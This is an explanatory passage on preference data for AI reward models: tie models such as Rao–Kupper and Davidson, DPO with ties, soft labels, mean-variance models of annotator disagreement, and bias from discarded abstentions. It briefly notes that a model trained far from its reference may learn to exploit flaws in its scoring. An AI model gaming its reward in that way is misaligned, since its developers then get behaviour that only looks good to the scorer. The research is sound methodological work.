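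A developer who chooses how to model ties is also choosing how strongly a tie pulls two answers' scores together. For answers that score 1.5 and 0.5, the half-vote rule pulls the difference towards zero with a force of 0.23, compared with 0.73 for an unexpected loss. With the parameters of the worked example, the force of a tie is 0.42 in the Rao–Kupper model and 0.16 in Davidson's.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the error that results when the Rao–Kupper model is correct but annotators have no tie button. They assume that annotators who see no difference choose at random, which on average has the same effect as half-votes. A preference model trained on these choices learns score gaps that are too small. In the worked example, it learns a win share of 65% and a score gap of 0.62 instead of 0.69. The error grows with the true gap but never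 exceeds log((1 + t²)/(2t)), which is 0.22 when t is 2 and 0.96 when t is 5.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of random choice. In Rao and Kupper's account, annotators below the threshold still perceive a small difference. If they follow that difference when forced to choose, their votes fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is no error to correct. The case for a tie button is strongest if forced choices between similar answers are mostly guesses. If those choices contain slight but real preferences, as NVIDIA hoped when it removed the button, a tie button discards some information.

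Liu and colleagues propose a correction for existing datasets that lack ties. At each training step, they use the formula to calculate the true gap that would have produced the learned one, and adjust the loss accordingly. The developer has to choose t because it cannot be estimated from a dataset without ties.

### The experiments of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested their ideas with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. It scores an answer by dividing the model's probability of writing it by a fixed reference copy's probability, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant β. The difference between two such scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO also has no outcome for ties, and a developer can add one in the same way.

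Liu and colleagues' correction raised the accuracy of a very small language model on Anthropic's comparisons from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% when t was 5. Ordinary DPO is a weak baseline here because it was barely better than guessing. With ties excluded, a larger model trained with the correction beat its ordinary counterpart in 55.8% of comparisons when the language model Llama 3 was the judge, and in 53.7% when Qwen2 was.

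Liu and colleagues also wanted to train on ties but had no human data that included them, so they used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label pairs in Anthropic's dataset as ties when the two responses were judged to be equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. These are far smaller shares than the 36.5% of ties that Sun and colleagues collected from people, although the tasks were very different. Because so few ties would hardly affect training on the full dataset, Liu and colleagues built smaller datasets with a higher proportion of ties.

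The advantage of the tie model grew with the proportion of tied pairs and was clearest when every pair was a tie. That all-ties case favors the tie model because ordinary DPO has to learn an arbitrary winner for each pair, while the tie model learns to leave the two responses about equally likely. The experiment shows that treating ties as wins does harm, but it does not compare the tie model with discarding ties.

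Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They worked on two translation tasks and one summarization task, and also had to construct their ties. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they trained a model with DPO on human comparisons, then labelled the pair with the smallest difference in score for each prompt as a tie. They set both tie parameters so that equal answers would tie half the time.

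They trained models in three ways:

- **Ordinary DPO on clear pairs only.** This is the usual practice of discarding ties.
- **Ordinary DPO on clear and tied pairs.** In translation, the version with the slightly higher score counted as the winner of each tied pair. In summarization, each tied pair kept the winner already recorded in the dataset. Performance fell on all three tasks.
- **DPO with a tie model on clear and tied pairs.** Both the Rao–Kupper and the Davidson versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs only, while staying closer to the reference model.

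With ties added, training changed the model less to reach the same quality of translations and summaries, but peak quality did not improve. Developers value the smaller change because a model that moves far from its starting point may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

The tie models also gave more sensible scores to answers of equal quality. Chen and colleagues tested the Chinese-to-English translation models on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied held-out pairs. The model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs scored one of two almost equally good translations far above the other. Its score differences between tied translations had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a difference of 5 already implies a 99% chance of winning. The standard deviation was 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper tie model and 2.0 with Davidson's.

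Differences this large affect how well a model can tell ties from wins. Chen and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify each test pair as clear or tied from its difference in score. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87.1% of the clear pairs but only 33.1% of the tied ones. The Rao–Kupper version identified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the tied ones. Ordinary DPO identified 62.1% of the ties when its training data included them, so some of the improvement comes from the data rather than the tie model.

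This is good evidence that a model trained only on clear comparisons can become overconfident about close ones. It is weaker evidence about human ties, because a tie in the translation tasks was a small difference in an automatic score. That is close to what Rao and Kupper assumed, but people may call ties for other reasons. Chen and colleagues wrote that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed at the time, and that annotation guidelines usually ruled ties out. Chatbot Arena had been recording ties since 2023, so the shortage was probably of suitable training data, not of human ties.

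### A video preference model in 2026

By 2026, developers were using tie models in larger systems. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's preference model for generated video, which was trained on 64,390 pairs of videos. It uses a Rao–Kupper loss from earlier work on video generation, with t set to 5, so the model gives two equally good videos a two-thirds chance of a tie.

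The ties in these data were calculated from ratings, not chosen by annotators. Five professional annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on motion, prompt match and visual quality, with motion and prompt match counting double. A pair became a tie if the two total scores differed by no more than one point, so a one-point difference in visual quality alone was a tie, while the same difference in motion alone was a win. The builders also discarded any pair in which neither video scored at least 2 on all three measures, which removes many of the ties that an annotator would call "both bad".

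The finished model matched human judgements on 72.2% of pairs in a public test that includes ties, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier model. Without the tied pairs, the figures were 86.6% and 73.6%. The project shows that a tie model is practical at this scale, but it is unclear how much, if at all, the tie model improved these results. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of the training data, the design of the scoring layer and a limit on large differences in score, but did not compare their loss with one that leaves ties out. The training objective in the main text also contains only the two-outcome Bradley–Terry terms, and the loss with ties appears in an appendix.

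### Why "I do not know" is not a tie

In both tie models, annotators are most likely to pick no winner when two answers are equally good, and become less likely to do so as the gap in quality widens. Abstentions caused by ignorance don't follow this pattern. Someone who knows no contract law may be unable to tell a correct legal answer from a badly mistaken one, so the chance of an abstention depends on the annotator and the prompt at least as much as on the gap in quality.

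Treating "don't know" replies as ties leads to underestimates of large gaps. Suppose that 100 people compare two legal answers. Sixty can judge them, and 48 of those (80%) prefer A. The other 40 don't know. If an analyst counts the 40 as ties, A's share falls to 68% under the half-vote rule. With the parameters of the worked example, the best-fitting strengths imply 68% in the Rao–Kupper model and 75% in Davidson's. If Davidson's v were fitted to this pair alone, it would account for the extra ties and the estimate would be 80%, but a preference model normally uses one value of v for the whole dataset.

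A single count of nonvoters can combine ties with abstentions. *Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II*, a study of toothpaste, found that 26.1% of a national panel and 20.8% of a local one expressed no preference. The researchers checked these nonvoters' response sheets and found that the adults had noticed no difference between the toothpastes, which makes their replies ties, while the children had given no information at all, which makes theirs abstentions.

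Some people who say "I don't know" mean something close to a tie. In *A General Treatment of Non-Response Data From Choice Experiments Using Logit Models*, Balcombe and Fraser (2009) studied "don't know" replies in an experiment on the nutrients that consumers want in food, and found that people gave this reply more often when the options were similar. An abstention can therefore contain some information about the gap between the options.

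Fenichel, Lupi and colleagues gave different groups of respondents different sets of answers in *Split-Sample Tests of "No Opinion" Responses in an Attribute-Based Choice Model*. Their results suggest that offering several "no opinion" options may distinguish people who are truly indifferent from people who choose "no opinion" to save effort. They also found that treating "no opinion" as "no", as earlier research had suggested, could substantially change the estimated preferences. For AI comparisons, the equivalent would be separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "I cannot judge".

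With abstentions recorded separately, an analyst can model a reply in two steps. The annotator first abstains with probability a, which may depend on the annotator's expertise and the difficulty of the prompt. Those who do not abstain then choose A, B or a tie, for example according to Davidson's model:

P(A wins) = (1 − a) · p_A / (p_A + p_B + v·√(p_A·p_B))

If the chance of abstaining, a, does not depend on the quality of the two answers, the abstentions have no effect on the estimated strengths. The scores would be the same if the analyst left the abstentions out, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Recording them is still useful, because the analyst can see which prompts and annotators produce abstentions, and whether abstentions are more common when the answers are similar. If a does depend on the answers, the two steps are no longer separate, and the analyst has to model how a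 changes with them.

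## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

HelpSteer2-Preference removed contested comparisons because it regarded disagreement as error in measuring one true preference. Other researchers think most of the disagreement is real. Annotators may want different things from an answer or read the prompt differently, and then neither side is mistaken. A preference model trained without those comparisons never learns that people are divided over such answers, but it still has to score them when a language model writes them during training.

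In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets to find out why annotators disagree. Three of the researchers had also worked on HelpSteer2-Preference.

### How often annotators disagree

The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and either called it a tie or said which response was slightly or significantly better. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these ratings into preferences by counting a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant. They included the pairs that NVIDIA had left out of the public release because of high disagreement.

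"Diverging Preferences" (Zhang et al., 2024) calls a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. These figures understate disagreement because they exclude pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences in opposite directions. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

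The 39% doesn't by itself show that people want different things. Suppose every pair had one correct winner, and each of four annotators independently picked the wrong response 12% of the time. They would still disagree on 40% of pairs. An error rate of 12% is plausible, because participants in the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat their choice in 32% of comparisons, which implies an error rate of up to 20% on each occasion. Strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as random error, because people who guess between two similar responses should mostly report slight preferences.

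### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent reasons for disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to test whether they chose the same categories. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so the categories are usable but leave room for judgement.

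| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two responses compare styles of hot pot, one in a numbered list and one under headings | 20% | 32% |
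| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat assume different amounts of physics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked how to discipline a pet physically, one response rejects the idea and the other lists ways | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one response says that it cannot be evaluated and the other offers an interpretation | 4% | 4% |
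| Complying or refusing | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response refuses and the other helps | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Asked a question that assumes Latinos are privileged, one response discusses privilege in general and the other corrects the assumption | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Asked for an algorithm in number theory, one response offers an unrelated method | 14% | 24% |

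The percentages add up to more than 100 because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators prefer longer responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A majority vote hides that disagreement by labeling one length as better. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset designed to test for harmful answers, which probably explains why disagreements over safety and refusal style appear only in MultiPref.

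### How much of the disagreement is error

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on learning from graded preferences, lists annotator disagreement as a cause of annotation errors, along with subjective judgement and cognitive biases. This challenges the view that disagreement is mostly a matter of taste. The table gives the challenge some support, since 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases involved errors.

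Some disagreements arise from errors in the responses, such as invented facts, rather than slips by annotators. Zhang and colleagues explain that annotators can miss such an error or differ over how much it matters. They argue that these errors account for a minority of cases, while more than 75% of disagreements involve causes such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The samples are small, but with 100 pairs the margin of error is seven or eight percentage points, so errors would still be a minority.

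A more serious problem is that the table has no category for careless annotators. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from existing judgements, without asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher who looks for a reason will usually find one, even if an annotator clicked the wrong button. If differences in length are just as common among pairs that annotators agreed on, they explain less of the disagreement than they appear to in the table. Showing the same annotators the same pairs again would be a better test, because they should repeat choices based on taste but few of their mistakes.

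Deleting pairs that annotators disagree on is a poor remedy even when the disagreement comes from error. If two annotators notice an invented fact and a third misses it, the majority is right, and deleting the pair discards a correct judgement about accuracy.

### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep a contested comparison is to train on a soft label, which gives the share of annotators on each side instead of a single winner. If s is the share who prefer answer A, the loss becomes

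loss = −s · log P(A beats B) − (1 − s) · log P(B beats A)

If three of four annotators prefer A, keeping the disagreement sets s to 0.75. The loss is then lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which means a score gap of 1.10 in the Bradley–Terry model. A majority vote instead sets s to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training pushes the scores apart without limit. The half-vote rule for ties uses the same formula with s set to 0.5.

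*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. Keeping every annotator's vote as a separate training example has much the same effect. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one vote at random for each item on each pass through the data minimizes the same expected loss as training on soft labels.

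They tested this on 10,000 small photographs that many people had classified. Measured against the full spread of human answers, a model trained on majority votes had a loss of 0.73, while soft labels and random votes both gave 0.51. Accuracy hardly changed, at 85.7% for majority votes and about 87% for the others. With only five votes per photograph, random votes did slightly better than soft labels (0.56 against 0.59), and the advantage was larger where the few votes matched the full spread poorly. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also have only three to five annotators per pair, so separate votes may be the safer choice there too. But the result may not carry over to preference data, where people can disagree because their tastes differ rather than because they are unsure what a photograph shows.

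Results for preference models are more mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares soft and majority labels for Bradley–Terry models of three sizes. After training on MultiPref, the largest model scored 72.6% on RewardBench with soft labels and 69.0% with majority labels, but the smallest scored 44.7% with soft labels and 58.6% with majority labels. Soft labels improved calibration more consistently, bringing the predicted chances of winning closer to the truth.

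The Bradley–Terry model also limits soft labels. It can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores, so a pair that splits annotators evenly still looks like a tie.

### Preference models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether preference models give a smaller score gap to contested pairs than to agreed ones, as they ideally would. They trained models based on Llama 3 on either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label as a separate example, then examined the score gaps on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. With both kinds of training, the gaps on contested pairs resembled those on agreed pairs.

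A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called ties. The gap for contested pairs was about halfway between the other two. But where annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the gap rose to 1.34, when it should have shrunk.

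Training on every label made the Bradley–Terry models less confident in general. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average win probability for the model's favored response fell from 79% to 67%. Training on every label has the same target as training on soft labels, so in theory it should lower confidence mainly on contested pairs. The models may not have been able to predict from the text which new pairs people would dispute.

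### Giving each answer a mean and a spread

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to have the model predict two numbers for each answer. The mean, μ, is how good people find the answer on average, and the spread, σ, is how much their opinions vary. The model treats an annotator's score for an answer as a draw from a normal (bell-shaped) curve with that mean and spread. The difference between the scores of A and B then also follows a normal curve, with

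mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. It is there because an annotator who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

Fixed cut-offs divide the curve into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 means A is slightly better, and anything above that means A is significantly better. Negative differences favour B, with the same cut-offs. The probability of each label is the area under the curve between its cut-offs, and training adjusts the means and spreads until these areas match the shares of annotators who chose each label.

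This lets the model distinguish a tie from a contested pair. For two answers with the same mean score, the table shows the predicted labels when the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 and when it has a standard deviation of 3.

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 30.9% |
| A slightly better | 15.7% | 12.5% |
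| Tie | 68.3% | 13.2% |
| B slightly better | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 30.9% |

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each model favored the response annotators preferred, and how well it detected contested pairs, meaning those with significant preferences in both directions. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more disputed than a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. A smaller score gap counted as a sign of dispute for Bradley–Terry models, while both a smaller gap and a large spread counted for the mean-variance model.

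| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating distribution | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The last model predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. It was the best at detecting disagreement but slightly less accurate. It also requires ratings, which MultiPref lacks.

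The mean-variance model thus detects some disagreement without losing accuracy. Its detection score of 0.615 is still modest, and the comparison with Bradley–Terry makes it look better than it is. A score below 0.5 means that a model's gaps tend to be larger on contested pairs, so large gaps can also help detect disagreement. A 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA preference model scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Treating its large gaps as a sign of dispute would have given a score of 0.600, almost as high as the mean-variance model's.

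Even so, a model that detects disagreement is useful because it costs less than hiring several annotators for every pair. A developer could use it to find contested pairs and remove them or treat them separately in training. Zhang and colleagues used one to find divisive prompts in a benchmark.

### What the anchors are for

The mean-variance model needs annotators to say how strongly they prefer a response. An earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues used only the winner of each comparison and did worse on both measures, with 53.3% accuracy and a detection score of 0.549 on MultiPref.

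*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that winners alone cannot determine the means and spreads. If two answers have means of 2 and 1 and spreads of 1, the first wins 76% of the time. It also wins 76% of the time if the means are 20 and 10 and the spreads are 10, so no number of comparisons can show which description is right. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs have a similar effect, because multiplying every mean and spread by ten would change how many preferences count as slight.

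The 2026 model uses anchors to fix the scale. An anchor is a yes-or-no label for whether a single answer exceeds a set level of quality. Each answer gets two, one for a low threshold and one for a high one, which together sort answers into bad, normal and good. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine the mean and spread of an answer's quality. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

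Anchors clearly improved accuracy on RewardBench, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1% for the middle-sized model trained on MultiPref. But the anchors came from AI models, not people. In one version, another preference model scored each answer, and the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. That preference model's own accuracy on RewardBench is 93.1%, so part of the gain may come from copying a better model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that keeping human disagreement improves accuracy.

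Developers also have to decide how to use the spread. In the 2026 study, choosing answers by a pessimistic score, the mean minus a multiple of the spread, led to better choices according to a larger preference model. This rule steers a chatbot away from answers that divide people. It may prevent bad answers, but it could also remove answers that a minority strongly prefers, and that loss would not show up if the judge gives each answer a single score.

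A mean and a spread also describe opinion poorly when annotators fall into two camps. If half of them rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, a normal curve centers on 3, a rating that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, propose a model that can learn a curve with several peaks. It refines random noise into a possible score, and repeating this many times traces out the range of opinion. They report that its predictions had more distinct peaks where annotators disagreed more. However, to learn from plain comparisons, the model needs artificial scores with a fixed gap between winner and loser, and these scores contain no information about camps.

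### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

Anchors and ratings both describe answers one at a time. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 20 Malaysian participants. The participants saw prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three AI responses. They marked each response as acceptable or not, rather than picking a winner, and briefly explained why. They could accept all three or none. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts in the final data.

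On 85 prompts (79.4%), at least two participants accepted each of two or more responses. If a builder kept only the most accepted response, the training target would lose the others. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can make it look as if there is a single preference, because the data will always contain a winner.

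Participants marked 625 of 963 responses, or 65%, as acceptable. If they had done so at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the observed 79.4%. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to accept a response, the share of prompts with several such responses fell to 21.5%, against about 18% expected by chance. These figures therefore provide little evidence that participants agreed on which particular responses were acceptable.

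The judgements of individual participants are better evidence. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases, so they often accepted a response that a single-winner rule would count as a loser. The researchers had chosen prompts likely to divide Malaysians, so the rate may be lower for ordinary requests. Participants also never said which acceptable response they liked best. Someone who accepts two responses may still clearly prefer one, and a comparison would record that preference correctly but not show that both were good enough.

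## Whether abstentions can be left out without bias

When annotators contradict one another, a builder at least has judgements to keep. An abstention leaves none. For an evaluator who wants to know what share of comparisons chatbot A wins, the harm from dropping abstentions depends on how A would have done in them:

error from discarding = m × (p_judged − p_abstained)

where m is the share of comparisons that end in an abstention, p_judged is A's share of the decisive comparisons, and p_abstained is the share of the abstentions that A would have won. If annotators abstain on 2% of comparisons, the error cannot exceed two percentage points. If they abstain on 30%, it can be large, and the evaluator has no direct way to observe p_abstained.

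### Three ways replies go missing

Statisticians distinguish three cases by asking what the chance of a missing reply depends on.

Replies are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a reply is missing has nothing to do with the comparison or the annotator, as when a server fault erases every tenth reply. The surviving replies are then a random sample of all replies, so leaving out the missing ones loses some precision but causes no bias.

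Replies are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance of an abstention depends only on information that the analyst has recorded. For example, annotators might abstain more often on tax law than on cooking, but within each topic, whether they abstain is unrelated to which answer they would have picked. Discarding the abstentions then gives cooking too much weight. The analyst can correct this by calculating A's share within each topic and averaging those shares, weighting each topic by its proportion of the original comparisons.

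Replies are *missing not at random* if their chance of being missing depends on the missing judgement itself, even after accounting for the observed data. An annotator who prefers a crude joke to a polite one might click "I do not know" rather than admit it. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) cites research by Berinsky that found this behavior in political surveys, where "don't know" let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. Averaging by topic cannot correct the resulting bias.

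An analyst can't tell from the recorded data alone whether replies are missing at random, because the evidence would be the missing replies. Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that assuming they are is rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. The simpler assumption that abstentions are missing completely at random is even harder to defend. In *Millionaire* (2018), a study of paid online labelling, most people who could skip speech clips skipped the difficult ones and answered several easy ones. Very few of their answers were wrong, so their work would look high in quality to anyone who didn't count the skipped clips.

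Feedback that people give without being asked has a similar problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some answers are more likely than others to draw any reaction, so a user who doesn't copy an answer may still like it.

Leaving out abstentions often does less harm in training than in evaluation. If abstention depends only on the prompt and the two answers, the decisive comparisons still show the right balance of preferences for each kind of prompt, and the model has fewer examples of difficult prompts. Evaluators usually publish one score per chatbot, averaged over all prompts, so a change in the mix of prompts directly affects that score.

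### A worked example

Suppose annotators compare chatbots A and B on 600 easy prompts and 400 hard ones. A wins 60% of the easy comparisons. It would win 30% of the hard ones if annotators judged them all, but they abstain on three-quarters of the hard comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Abstentions | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 0 | 360 | 240 |
| Hard | 400 | 300 | 30 | 70 |
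| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 390 | 310 |

If annotators had judged everything, A would have won 360 easy comparisons and 120 hard ones, or 48%, so B is the better chatbot. Discarding the abstentions gives A 390 of 700, or 55.7%, and the half-vote rule gives it 540 of 1,000, or 54%, so both methods wrongly rank A above B.

A larger sample would not help. The margin of error on the 55.7% is 3.7 points, so the evaluator would already report a statistically significant lead for A. Ten times as many comparisons would only make the wrong answer look more certain. As Manski explains, more data reduces statistical imprecision but cannot reveal what the missing replies would have been.

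The evaluator can recover the right answer if someone recorded which prompts are hard and if abstentions on those prompts are unrelated to which chatbot the annotator would have picked. Each of the 100 replies on hard prompts then gets a weight of four, because it represents four hard comparisons. A's total becomes 360 + 4 × 30 = 480, or 48%.

This method, inverse probability weighting, divides each reply by the chance that it would be recorded, here 0.25. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) uses it for a related problem, in which a comparison enters the data only if a person has encountered both items. Weighting raises the margin of error, in this example to 4.3 points, so B's lead would not be statistically significant. Weighting also fails for any kind of prompt on which everybody abstains, because there are no replies to weight.

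The corrected result is fragile too. A has 390 wins and needs more than 110 of the 300 missing comparisons, or about 37%, to win overall. Based on the recorded replies to hard prompts, it would get 30%. A would therefore win overall if it did modestly better on the hard prompts that people skipped than on those they judged.

An evaluator can put bounds on A's share without assuming anything about how the 300 missing comparisons would have gone. If A would have lost them all, its share is 39%, and if it would have won them all, its share is 69%. Manski calls this approach agnostic. The width of the range always equals the share of comparisons that are missing.

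| Assumption about the 300 abstentions | A's share |
|---|---|
| They would split like all the recorded replies (discarding) | 55.7% |
| They would split evenly (half-vote rule) | 54% |
| They would split like the recorded hard replies (weighting) | 48% |
| A would win between 20% and 40% of them | 45% to 51% |
| None | 39% to 69% |

Each of the first three assumptions gives an exact figure, but only one of them is right. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions lead to more precise but less credible conclusions.

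The usual objection to such ranges is that they are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, had come to that view by 1977. But an evaluator can see from a range of 39% to 69% that the winner depends on an assumption about the abstentions, which 55.7% or 54% alone would not show. With 5% abstentions the range is five points wide, which is often narrow enough to show which side wins.

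### What an abstention can mean

The calculation treats every abstention as a hidden vote, but some abstentions may hide no vote. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling texts, allows a text's true label to be undefined, and a comparison can likewise have no true winner. The best way to handle an abstention depends on why the annotator abstained.

| Reason for abstaining | What a forced vote would probably show | Reasonable treatment |
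|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | A slight preference | Count it as a tie |
| Each answer is better in a different way | Whichever quality the annotator thought of first | Record it separately, or report results with either winner |
| The annotator lacks the knowledge | A guess | Ask someone who has it |
| The annotator wants to save effort | An ordinary preference, perhaps a hasty one | Ask again, or reweight |

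Survey researchers have argued for sixty years about lack of knowledge and low effort. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. He concluded that they had no opinion but answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI feedback data contain them too. On this view, offering a "don't know" option removes noise.

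The psychologist Jon Krosnick took the opposite view, that offering a "no opinion" option encourages people to skip the work of forming an opinion. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion". Offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest, and many survey organizations now leave it out. NVIDIA removed the tie button for much the same reason.

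Elkjær and Wlezien reopened the question with an online experiment on 4,810 American adults. They asked everyone about eight political issues, including abortion, border security and the estate tax, and offered "don't know" to a random group. Both groups could skip questions. People with the option gave fewer opinions, and those who did give one felt surer of it. Offering the option changed support for a policy on only some issues, usually by one to three percentage points, and mainly on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics. The researchers also asked this group three of the questions again without the option. One respondent complained that the new answer on the estate tax was "forced and therefore invalid".

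Shifts of one to three points suggest that the worked example, with its 75% abstention rate on hard prompts, is an extreme case. But Elkjær and Wlezien found substantial effects on the gaps between groups when the questions were demanding. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the people with an opinion prefer answer A, among specialists and non-specialists alike, but 10% of specialists and 40% of non-specialists have no opinion. If everyone must choose and those without an opinion guess at random, A gets 77% from specialists and 68% from non-specialists, a nine-point gap that doesn't reflect any difference in taste.

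### Hesitation over kidneys

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested the assumptions behind discarding abstentions and the half-vote rule. They showed participants 15 pairs of hypothetical patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and asked which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin instead, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

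| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Popular patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed, 275 coin flips discarded | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips as half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |

The forced result lies between the other two, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both simple rules. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped a coin would have favored the more popular patient by about 71 to 29 if forced to choose. That split is closer than the one among people who chose freely, but far from even.

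On its own, this pattern fits the Rao–Kupper model, in which people call a tie when they see only a small difference, but the individual questions are harder to explain that way. On one of them, 35 of the 62 people flipped a coin, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. The model would predict that about 71% of people choose the more popular patient when forced to choose, but 54 of the 60 people who had to choose (90%) did so. Nearly everyone who flipped the coin would apparently have chosen that patient if forced. Another question gave a similar result, with 29 coin flips and 92% choosing the more popular patient when forced.

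McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. They notice the difference and know which patient it favors, but seem to think it should not decide who gets the kidney. Annotators could behave the same way when two AI answers differ only in a trivial formatting detail. Forced choices would then train a preference model to score answers on a detail that annotators thought irrelevant.

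In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the choices of 106 people who had flipped the coin at least once. For 29 people, the best explanation was that the patients differed little, and for 22, it was that both patients were attractive candidates. A general-purpose neural network fitted best for another 30, but that fit does not explain why they abstained. Nobody's choices were best explained by the idea that people hesitate unless one patient is better in every respect. These classifications are rough because they are based on only 20 choices per person, but they make it unlikely that everyone abstains for the same reason.

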